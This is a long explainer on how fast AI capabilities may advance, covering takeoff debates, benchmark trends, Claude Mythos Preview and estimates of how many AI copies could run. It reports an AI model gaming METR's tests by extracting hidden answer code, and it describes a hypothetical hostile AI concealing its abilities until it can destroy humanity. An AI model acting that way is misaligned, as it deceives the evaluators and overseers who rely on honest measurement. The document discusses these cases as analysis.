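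This was one of the main questions in the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky imagined a small team making some deep discoveries, combining them with published work, and building an AI able to improve itself. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe this. Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 10%.

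Hanson thought that what a mind knows matters far more than its basic design. He compared minds to cities. New York has badly placed roads and subways, but a new city with a perfect layout would attract few residents, because most of New York's value is in its contents. He also argued that knowledge accumulates from many small contributions, so a group that shares its improvements should advance faster than any team working alone. Yudkowsky answered that general tricks, such as the scientific method, can make acquiring knowledge faster, and that humans and chimpanzees have mostly the same brain areas but very different abilities.

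Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the size of the leap. Hanson calculated that the AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings, in about a week. Yudkowsky said this misdescribed his view. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point. It would then grow by two to six orders of magnitude before it could develop advanced nanotechnology, and grow further after that. Much of their argument was about whether AI could rapidly improve itself, which is a separate possible source of sudden progress.

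AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, few of which caused large jumps. Anyone who expects intelligence to be different needs evidence that it is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to produce jumps. Christiano adds that a single trick often transforms an individual project but rarely the world's best system, because leading teams have already made the easy improvements.

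One of Paul Christiano's readers suggested that a new algorithm could occasionally solve a kind of problem hundreds of times faster than the old one. Christiano said he knew of no case with significant economic impact, and that even one would make him more sympathetic to a fast takeoff. The only example the reader could offer was unpublished and, by their own account, rather academic.

### Starting high

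Some features of a new technology start at a high level, which AI Impacts calls "starting high". The first aeroplane didn't fly far or fast, but it was already 40 feet wide. Human-level AI might also start high on features that matter. For example, nine-tenths of a general intelligence may not be much use, just as half a word processor isn't.

An important new ability almost always serves some older purpose, such as making a profit, so a jump would have to break an existing trend. A new ability could therefore cause a jump by starting at a high level, but that possibility doesn't by itself make a jump more likely. People of very different ability do useful work, which is also some evidence that general intelligence doesn't have to be complete before it is useful.

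One version of the argument for a jump treats human ability as the threshold. In a world run by humans, an AI slightly worse than us might be worth little, while one slightly better might be worth a great deal. AI Impacts replies that people vary widely in skill and that AI will overtake them at different times on different tasks, so there is no single moment when AI becomes competitive with humans.

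### Uneven skills

A system that replaces a person has to be good enough at every part of the job. By the time it reaches the required standard in its weakest skill, it may be far beyond human level in the others. Self-driving cars could become excellent at noticing bicycles long before they are safe enough to drive alone. If cities kept them off the road until they met that standard, bicycle safety might improve abruptly when they were allowed on.

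The same could happen with AI in general. Suppose a system can do 90% of the work in some process almost instantly, and people do the remaining 10% at their usual pace. The process then runs ten times as fast as before:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the work that people still do)

If AI does 99% of the work, the speed-up is a hundredfold. At 100%, humans no longer limit the speed-up, which depends only on how fast the machines are. If AI acquires the missing skills one at a time, the rise is steep but continuous. If a single missing skill accounts for the whole of the last 10%, and AI acquires it all at once, the speed-up jumps from tenfold to whatever the machines' speed allows, and this could happen in thousands of jobs if they all need that skill.

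The usual reply is that AI doesn't need to replace anybody all at once. People do the parts of a job that a system can't, so its strengths become useful early. Drivers have relied on computers to navigate for years, so self-driving cars won't bring a jump in navigation. Christiano expects that humans will be contributing only modestly to a process by the time they drop out of it completely. Yudkowsky answers that this isn't how people dropped out of playing Go at the highest level, or how horses dropped out of transport.

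AI Impacts considers the argument successfully countered but admits an exception. A driver who is still steering can use a computer's maps but not its reaction speed. Where an AI's advantage is speed, working with a human cancels most of it, so performance jumps when the human is removed. I find this the hardest argument for a jump to dismiss, because it doesn't require a discontinuity in the technology or a neglected idea.

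### What Yudkowsky and Christiano predicted in 2021

Most of these disputes came up again in September 2021, when Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay and the two then argued in a chat room (both texts are in Yudkowsky and Christiano). By then GPT-3, a language model that could write plausible text on almost any subject, was a year old, and OpenAI had just released Codex, which wrote computer code.

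Christiano expected AI to become gradually more valuable in many industries, starting out worse than people in each field, then matching them, then pulling ahead. Around the time it matched them, its impact might take about a year to double, rather than weeks. He predicted that investment would grow from perhaps $10 billion a year on AI research to something like trillions. He also thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. He argued that if some AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then years earlier there should have been one that could do it in a month, and that earlier system would be the one that mattered.

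Yudkowsky forecast growth of about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died, partly because he thought regulation could keep new technology off the market. A company might have the technology for a true self-driving car, for example, but the world could end before regulators approved it. He also expected the dangerous system to be an odd prototype on the edge of the field, with no close predecessor that had earned a trillion dollars. He thought this could happen even with a trillion-dollar AI industry, because the prototype could come from a part of it that few others had invested in.

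Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find something to bet on and mostly failed. Yudkowsky's distinctive prediction was about the end of the world, and before then he expected much the same as Christiano or had no firm opinion. For example, he wouldn't have been very surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years, or if it had improved dramatically within two. Christiano objected that someone who made so few advance predictions shouldn't claim that events had caught other people unprepared. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's forecasts were so loosely tied to his conclusion that they could all come true and the world could still end abruptly.

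They also didn't agree on how to measure progress. Christiano proposed revenue, economic growth, and the falling amount of computation needed for a given task. Yudkowsky doubted that any of these tracked what mattered, and didn't think anyone could measure the overall rate of AI progress. Christiano came to think that regulation explained much of the difficulty. If the law can keep a powerful AI from earning money, its revenue isn't a reliable sign of whether its abilities jumped.

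Three months later, Yudkowsky and Christiano did find a disagreement, over whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad within the next few years. Astral Codex Ten reports that Yudkowsky thought this a little more likely. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, which counts slightly in his favour. However, early success in mathematics is at least as much evidence of fast progress as of a jump.

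Christiano has done better on the investment forecast. Yudkowsky said that spending on the scale Christiano described sounded close to impossible under Yudkowsky's model, but companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Christiano was wrong about the chipmaker Nvidia. He expected competition to erode its prices and the company to lose ground to others exposed to AI. Nvidia's continued dominance is weak evidence against the idea that heavy investment stops anyone from staying far ahead.

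Christiano has put the chance of a fast takeoff at roughly 30%, and the chance of something like Yudkowsky's more extreme picture at 10% to 20%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the historical estimate, because output could double within a year without any single advance far above the trend. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's slow takeoff a 69% chance at the time, about four points lower than before the debate.

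### How large language models changed the arguments

Developers made language models more capable largely by training similar designs on more data with more computation, and they sold weak versions years before strong ones existed. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that AI will start at a high level of capability. Christiano thought the first Codex was almost useless, but it was still a product that people could try and developers could improve. He had said that the chance of a jump depends on whether somebody builds the first version before or after it would be a very big deal, and developers built the first language models before that point.

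The single-insight argument is also weaker, especially the version in which a small team in a basement makes the breakthrough. A small team with a clever idea can't easily match systems that take vast amounts of computation to train. The transformer, the network design behind these systems, may well have been a key insight, but it arrived when models were too weak for it to transform the world. Christiano also believed it brought no huge gain over making earlier designs larger.

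Hanson didn't clearly win the argument, however. He expected AI either to need a lot of knowledge entered by hand or to come from digital copies of human brains. Language models instead acquired their knowledge from raw text through a general learning method, as Yudkowsky had thought possible. Yudkowsky said that events had gone further toward his side of the debate with Hanson than even he had expected.

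The evolutionary argument has weakened but still stands. In 2021 Yudkowsky described GPT-3's generality as broad but shallow, and said that researchers might still find the deeper kind that separates humans from chimpanzees. Such a discovery would make less difference with each new model that does difficult work across many fields. Ngo's point about computation, however, supports the argument. Developers have far more computing power than they did in 2021, so if they have overlooked something important, finding it now could produce a bigger jump.

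Gradual training also does little to resolve the worry about uneven skills, since a model can improve steadily and still lack one ability that many jobs require. A smooth trend in a technical score doesn't guarantee a smooth trend in what a model can do. In a discussion reported by Astral Codex Ten, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in how well models predict text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that no one had been able to use those scores to predict which new abilities would appear, or when. Christiano responded that he would happily predict gradual change in the things people care about directly, such as the jobs AI does or the money it earns.

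Even those measures could mislead if an AI concealed its abilities. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a hostile AI whose IQ is 200, doubles every six months, and must reach 800 before it can build a weapon capable of destroying humanity. Its best plan is to act harmless for the year that two doublings take. Its real ability would rise smoothly, but observers would see very little change before the catastrophe.

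## Has AI progress been smooth so far?

The broadest measures of AI ability have risen steeply but fairly regularly. The rise became steeper around 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In April 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was roughly half a year ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend. Scores on individual tests have been much more erratic, and since 2022 researchers have debated whether some abilities really appear suddenly.

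### Sudden abilities or harsh scoring?

Jason Wei and colleagues started the argument in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 trained with less than about 2 × 10²² FLOP scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, and scores rose sharply above that level. Cases like this looked like small discontinuities and raised the worry that a dangerous ability could appear with as little warning.

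Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They found that two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in one large collection of tests. One rule gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the same GPT-3 models improved smoothly. They also made image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

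For example, suppose a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. If each step has the same chance *p* of going right, regardless of the others, the chance of finishing the job is *p*⁵⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of finishing a 50-step job | Length of job finished half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 36% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |

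Accuracy per step rises by nine percentage points from the top row to the bottom, while the chance of finishing the 50-step job rises from almost zero to more than half. The last column is log 0.5 ÷ log *p*, which roughly doubles each time the error rate halves. Tracking that number would show steady progress, even though results on the 50-step job alone would show a long period of failure followed by rapid success.

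Schaeffer and colleagues explained many of the sudden rises, but their explanation doesn't make such rises unimportant or easy to predict. A person who wants a whole job done gets no value from 45 correct steps if the job takes more, and neither does an attacker. To predict when an AI system will be able to do the job, a forecaster would have to know the system's accuracy per step and the number of steps, and for most real jobs nobody knows either.

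Later work also found cases that the scoring rule doesn't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, showed that models stay at chance level on some tests until their error in predicting text falls below a threshold, even when the scoring gives partial credit. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), by Schaeffer and a different group of colleagues, found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong answer.

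In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave weaker models extra training on a task, which makes the ability to do it appear earlier. In some cases, this let them predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. This is useful, but the range is short, since the increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was much larger.

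Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, have recently climbed fast. The best score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%.

Harsh scoring probably explains only part of this climb, because the underlying ability also improved very quickly. If each problem were like the 50-step job, accuracy per step would have risen from about 94.2% to 99.95%. The error rate per step would have fallen about 120-fold in fourteen months, halving every two months. Assuming a different number of steps barely changes that factor. The calculation is rough because the problems vary in difficulty and Epoch AI revised the set after launch. Two scores fourteen months apart also can't show whether the climb was steady.

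### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced a measure much like the last column of the table. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon usually needs much less than two hours for such a task, so the measure describes how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can work alone.

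METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

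On this measure, the best models went from a few seconds in 2019 to nearly two hours in 2025, doubling about every seven months. METR suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024. Its update, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the doubling time over three periods:

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
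|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

For models from before 2023, METR kept its original estimates in both columns. Growth is faster in more recent periods with either set of tasks. But the new set also made the slope between GPT-4 and GPT-5 steeper, because it lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

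Time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, according to one of its main authors, writing for METR (2026). At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, they would have grown about 2.4-fold, and sixfold growth would have taken 18 months. A forecast based on the old pace would therefore have been about nine months behind by the end of the period. This gap built up over a series of releases rather than through any single model.

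The measure has become less reliable as models have improved. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Only five tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to an Understanding AI article that also quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

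Errors in the estimated task lengths can also bias the results. A METR (2026) analysis suggests that correcting for them might lower the time horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. These errors probably inflate the time horizons of the strongest models most, and so make recent progress look faster than it was.

Cheating also makes progress harder to measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in METR's tests more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) puts the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It relied on other test scores and the long-term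 trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. With a range this wide, a real jump equal to several months of progress could easily go unnoticed.

The trend also describes a fairly narrow kind of work. METR notes that time horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but time horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from very different levels.

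### The acceleration around 2024

METR's estimates don't show whether the speed-up was general. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: METR's time horizons, an index of mathematical ability, an index based on WeirdML (a set of machine-learning problems), and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests.

The indexes have to compare models that took different tests. They do this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every question together. In the mathematics index, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

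chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

where *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If *a* is 1, the chance is about 5% for a model three units below the difficulty and about 95% for a model three units above. Ability can therefore rise at a constant rate while a score stays near zero, shoots up and then levels off. By estimating ability instead of averaging raw scores, the index removes most of that distortion.

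Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. Because they compared the curves on these predictions, a flexible curve couldn't score best just by fitting the earlier data closely.

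Progress since 2023 had accelerated on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. The best predictions on all three came from using two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump above the others and then improved two to three times as fast. The cause could be any of several changes that developers made within a few months of one another: using more computation to run models, training them more by trial and error, and having them write out their reasoning.

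A single straight line fitted the WeirdML data best, with no sign of acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that developers haven't trained for as heavily. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

Computers can check most answers in mathematics and programming, which makes these subjects well suited to training by trial and error. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check. Three of its four measures showed acceleration, but all three draw heavily on mathematics and programming, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

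Whether this episode counts as a discontinuity depends on the baseline. It broke the 2023 trend, but it involved many models from several companies rather than one system far ahead of the others. It also fits a pattern in AI Impacts' historical cases, where sharp changes in the rate of progress usually came with jumps.

Some of the other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the data aren't enough to determine how fast progress will be from here. The same METR author notes that in one forecasting model, the first AI able to automate coding arrives anywhere between 2028 and 2050, depending on how sharply time horizons accelerate.

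### How big a jump was Claude Mythos Preview?

Mythos Preview is the best recent test of whether a single model can jump ahead, because Anthropic and outside groups measured it in several ways. The main source is its system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. In it, Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests. Most of these tests are internal, so the scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

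Anthropic's models had followed a nearly straight line on this index, and Mythos Preview scored well above it. The system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, gives figures that allow a direct estimate of the size of the jump. The earlier line rose by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it:

5.8 ÷ 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months

Anthropic reported the change as a speed-up of between 1.86 and 4.3 times, depending on when the faster period begins. Both figures mostly reflect the same jump, averaged over different intervals. The higher figure starts from Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview. Two months of progress at 4.3 times the usual rate puts a model about 6.6 months ahead of the earlier trend. The lower figure starts from Claude Opus 4.5, released about four and a half months before Mythos Preview, and implies a lead of just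 under four months. A reasonable range for the lead is therefore four to seven months.

All of these estimates depend on which tests Anthropic included. Most of its tests had become too easy to give an accurate measure of Mythos Preview, so the model's score has wide error bars. Anthropic says the gains it can identify came from human research, without significant help from AI, but it hasn't published the details.

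METR's result is too imprecise to confirm or refute the jump. According to Metavert, METR put the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. At the trend's doubling time of 89 days, the time horizon would have reached about 19 hours by April, so 16 hours is unremarkable. But the confidence interval spans 2.7 doublings, or about eight months of progress, so a five-month jump could easily fit inside it.

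The clearest outside evidence of a jump is in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Those tests mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw in software. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws reported at 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered selected organizations up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for flaws, so more searching may explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and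 raised four false alarms. Earlier AI tools had already examined the code, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview did better than those tools.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, with the biggest gains on multi-step simulated attacks. The table compares the three estimates.

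| Measure | Estimated lead over earlier trend | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capabilities index | About 5 months | 4 to 7 months by different methods; too few hard tests |
| METR's time horizon | No clear lead | Interval covers 8 months of progress |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | About 7 months | 3 to 13 months; mostly about exploiting known flaws |

A lead of five to seven months is about a twentieth of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum for a discontinuity, and much smaller even than the jump in computer chess.

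However, that scale makes jumps look small when a field is moving fast. With time horizons doubling every 89 days, six months of progress multiplies them about fourfold. Anthropic considered the model's hacking skills dangerous enough to limit it to selected organizations, which suggests that a jump can matter even if it is smaller than ten years of progress.

Comparing Mythos Preview with Anthropic's own earlier models may also exaggerate the jump. A discontinuity in AI as a whole would have to show up in the best system in the world, whoever built it. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, reports that the writer Ramez Naam tried to put the model on Epoch AI's public scale. Naam estimated that Anthropic's models had been well behind OpenAI's, and that Mythos Preview took a narrow lead without breaking the industry trend. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes that this analysis is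 meaningful. On hacking, where Epoch AI did compare models from different companies, Mythos Preview was still clearly ahead.

### Whether the faster pace lasted

The later models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 were weaker than Mythos Preview, and both landed on the old trend line. If Mythos Preview had started a period of faster progress, later models should have moved further and further above that line.

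Claude Mythos 5 followed in June 2026. Anthropic gave it 161.3 points, up from 158.9 for Mythos Preview. A gain of 2.4 points in two months is about 14 points a year, almost exactly the old rate. At 4.3 times the old rate, the gain would have been nearly 10 points. Anthropic concluded that progress was following a higher line with the same slope as before.

In July, Claude Opus 5 became the first Opus model to score above the old line, at 162.1 points. Anthropic saw no further change in slope but said the evidence wasn't conclusive. In the September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic recalculated all the scores and put Mythos 5 at 159.5 and Mythos 5.1 at 162.0, a gain of 2.5 points in twelve weeks, or about 11 a year. By then Anthropic thought the evidence suggested a one-time jump that had raised the whole line. The introduction of reasoning models had a more lasting effect because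 it changed the slope as well as the level.

The error bars on these scores extend several points in each direction, and four points corresponds to about three and a half months of progress. Even with this uncertainty, the scores make a lasting fourfold acceleration very unlikely, but a modest one would be hard to detect.

Anthropic's system cards report METR's conclusions from two outside checks. In the first, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR considered the results consistent with roughly on-trend progress. In the second, Mythos 5.1 did unusually well in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. METR took this as a sign of above-trend progress in some skills useful for AI research, although the model was still below expert level on tasks that depend on judgement.

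## How many copies of an AI system could be run?

Estimates of how many copies of a human-level AI could run at once go from about 20,000 to several billion. Nearly all of them come from the same division:

number of copies = available compute ÷ compute per copy

The number of copies that could be run depends on how much computing power is available and how much each copy needs, both measured in FLOP per second. Forecasters can estimate the available computing power fairly well, because they can count chips and extrapolate sales. They disagree mostly about how much each copy needs, since nobody knows how much computation an AI will need to do a person's job.

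### Reusing the training hardware

Many estimates start with the hardware that trained the model. That hardware can run many copies at once mainly because training involves far more text than a single copy handles. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because the computer also has to work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust it. That is only three times as many per token, but a model trains on trillions of tokens, and a copy that writes ten tokens a second would need more than 3,000 years to write one trillion.

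Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies comes from a footnote in Cold Takes. He assumes that the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The amount of computation used in training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That number equals 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, and is over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves.

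Karnofsky adapted these inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the compute that AI will need by comparing it with the human brain. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate, and his training figure is ten times the amount she expected to be available in 2036. He chose assumptions under which AI arrives fairly soon, and says that her central assumptions would give an even higher number of copies. Under her assumptions, each copy needs ten times as much compute to run, but training also needs much more, so somebody must have more hardware by the time human-level AI exists. If training takes 10³⁵ FLOP and a copy uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the same division gives about three trillion copies running for a year.

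The number of copies that could run at once also depends on how long training took. If training took a year, the chips used for it could run 300 million copies at once. If it took 100 days, the developer must have had 3.65 times as many chips, enough to run almost 1.2 billion copies. Because the copies don't sleep, 300 million of them could work all 168 hours of the week, matching the hours of about 1.3 billion people in 40-hour jobs.

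Tom Davidson has made a similar calculation for a real model, GPT-4. He puts its training compute at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which is 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, so he infers it from a rule of thumb that training uses compute most efficiently with about 20 tokens of text per parameter:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens = 120 × parameters²

This gives about 500 billion parameters, so the model needs 10¹² FLOP to produce each token. The training hardware could produce three million tokens per second. Davidson allows ten tokens per second for each copy, which is deliberately generous, to cover everything a person thinks, says and writes. At that rate, the hardware could run 300,000 copies.

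GPT-4 couldn't do most people's jobs, so these are 300,000 copies of GPT-4 and not 300,000 workers. The method is still useful for seeing how the number changes as models grow. The parameter count cancels out, leaving

copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

Training on ten trillion tokens over 115 days, with each copy running at ten tokens per second, again gives about 300,000 copies. If a developer makes the model ten times as large and trains it on ten times as much text, training takes 100 times the compute, but each copy needs only ten times as much to run, so the training hardware can run ten times as many copies. On that pattern, Davidson expected about three million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

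Other assumptions about running costs give very different answers. Suppose that in 2030 a developer trains a model with 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days, several thousand times the compute behind GPT-4, and owns the equivalent of about 100 million H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power.)

| Assumption about running costs | Copies at once in 2030 |
|---|---|
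| The ratio of training compute to compute per token stays where it was for GPT-3 | 8,000 to 90,000 |
| A copy uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a common estimate for the human brain | 22 million |
| The model is 100 times as large as GPT-4, and each chip produces a hundredth as many tokens | 20 million to 225 million |
| Efficiency gains keep the cost per token at GPT-4's level | 6 billion |

The ranges depend on how fast a copy has to work to count as one person. The low ends are based on ten words per second, and the high ends on typing speed, which is a little under one word per second. The 6 billion figure is also based on ten words per second, and is extrapolated from an estimate of ChatGPT's traffic in 2024.

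The GPT-3 ratio is the least plausible assumption. By the formula above, it implies that a model in 2030 will train on no more text than GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, which developers passed long ago. The flat-cost assumption is more reasonable than it looks, because OpenAI's prices didn't rise between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but it requires efficiency gains to offset all further growth in model size.

All four calculations also assume that an AI needs the same number of tokens as a person to do the same work. If it needs a thousand times as many, the brain-based estimate falls from 22 million to 22,000. With some allowance for this, the methods suggest that somewhere between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of copies could be run, and most point towards the upper end.

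### From tokens to working days

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an article for Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) tried to measure work directly. They estimated how many tokens OpenAI could produce in a day, then divided by the number that would match one person's daily work. This gives a number of human-equivalent workers, but only for tasks the AI can already do.

They estimated OpenAI's output in two ways. First, they put the company's hardware at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, of which 44% ran models for users. Chips running a model usually reach a fraction of their rated speed, which the researchers assumed was 5% to 30%. That leaves about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. They guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, which takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, so the hardware could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

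The second method starts from usage. ChatGPT was sending around four billion messages a day, at perhaps 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter for businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models brings the total to 20 trillion tokens. The researchers combined the two methods and settled on a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. To convert this to workers, they used two measures of a human working day:

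| Measure of an eight-hour working day | Tokens per day | Workers from 19 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed of about 380 words per minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Tokens that GPT-5 uses on METR's software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 million to 24 million |

The thinking-speed conversion again assumes that a token from GPT-5 is as useful as a token of human thought. The other conversion is based on how many tokens GPT-5 used on actual software tasks. It typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour, so eight hours of such work would take eight times as many. But software tasks may not be typical. In translation, for example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than the thinking-speed conversion gives for a human translator.

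Denain and colleagues' combined estimate has a median of seven million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of the interval is about 750 times the bottom. The median is more than three times the workforce of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million staff.

The article compares this estimate with the older method of dividing compute by the brain's estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Spread over a day, 10²⁵ FLOP is 1.16 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, enough for about 116,000 brains. The article describes this as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate of seven million, but the difference is only about 60-fold. A 500-fold gap would fit an estimate of 58 million, and the abstract mentions "tens of millions" of digital workers, so the 500-fold figure may be left over from an earlier draft.

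Part of the 60-fold gap arises because the seven million workers each work eight hours a day, while the 116,000 brains run for 24. Converting the brains to eight-hour workers gives about 350,000, which narrows the gap to 20-fold. With Karnofsky's lower figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for a human-level AI, the number of workers rises to 3.5 million, half the token-based median. The gap between the two methods' estimates is therefore no larger than the uncertainty about how much computation a brain does.

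### The world's chips

Whether AI systems will outnumber people depends more on the world's total AI hardware than on the cluster that trained a particular model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. A company whose AI could do highly paid remote work could afford to outbid most other customers for the rest.

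Li and Bye (2026) made an estimate on this scale in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. Their agents are models working in continuous sessions, such as the models behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye therefore took the amount of this memory they expected to be shipped from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many chips it would supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run.

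The researchers found that this hardware could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. Running without a break, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as eight billion full-time employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls this figure an upper bound, although it is based on the researchers' central estimate of the hardware supply.

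These totals compare hours of work rather than output. An agent may do far more than a person in an hour, or its work may be unusable. The totals also assume that all the new chips run agents all the time, but developers use many of their chips for training and experiments, and delays in building data centres may leave others idle.

Customers may not want so many agents, either. Li and Bye calculate that if just a fifth of this compute served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If revenue at the leading developers keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster than that, prices will have to fall or some of the compute will go unused.

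### Why the estimates are so far apart

The table puts the main estimates side by side. They cover different hardware at different dates, and they don't all count the same thing.

| Estimate | Hardware | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
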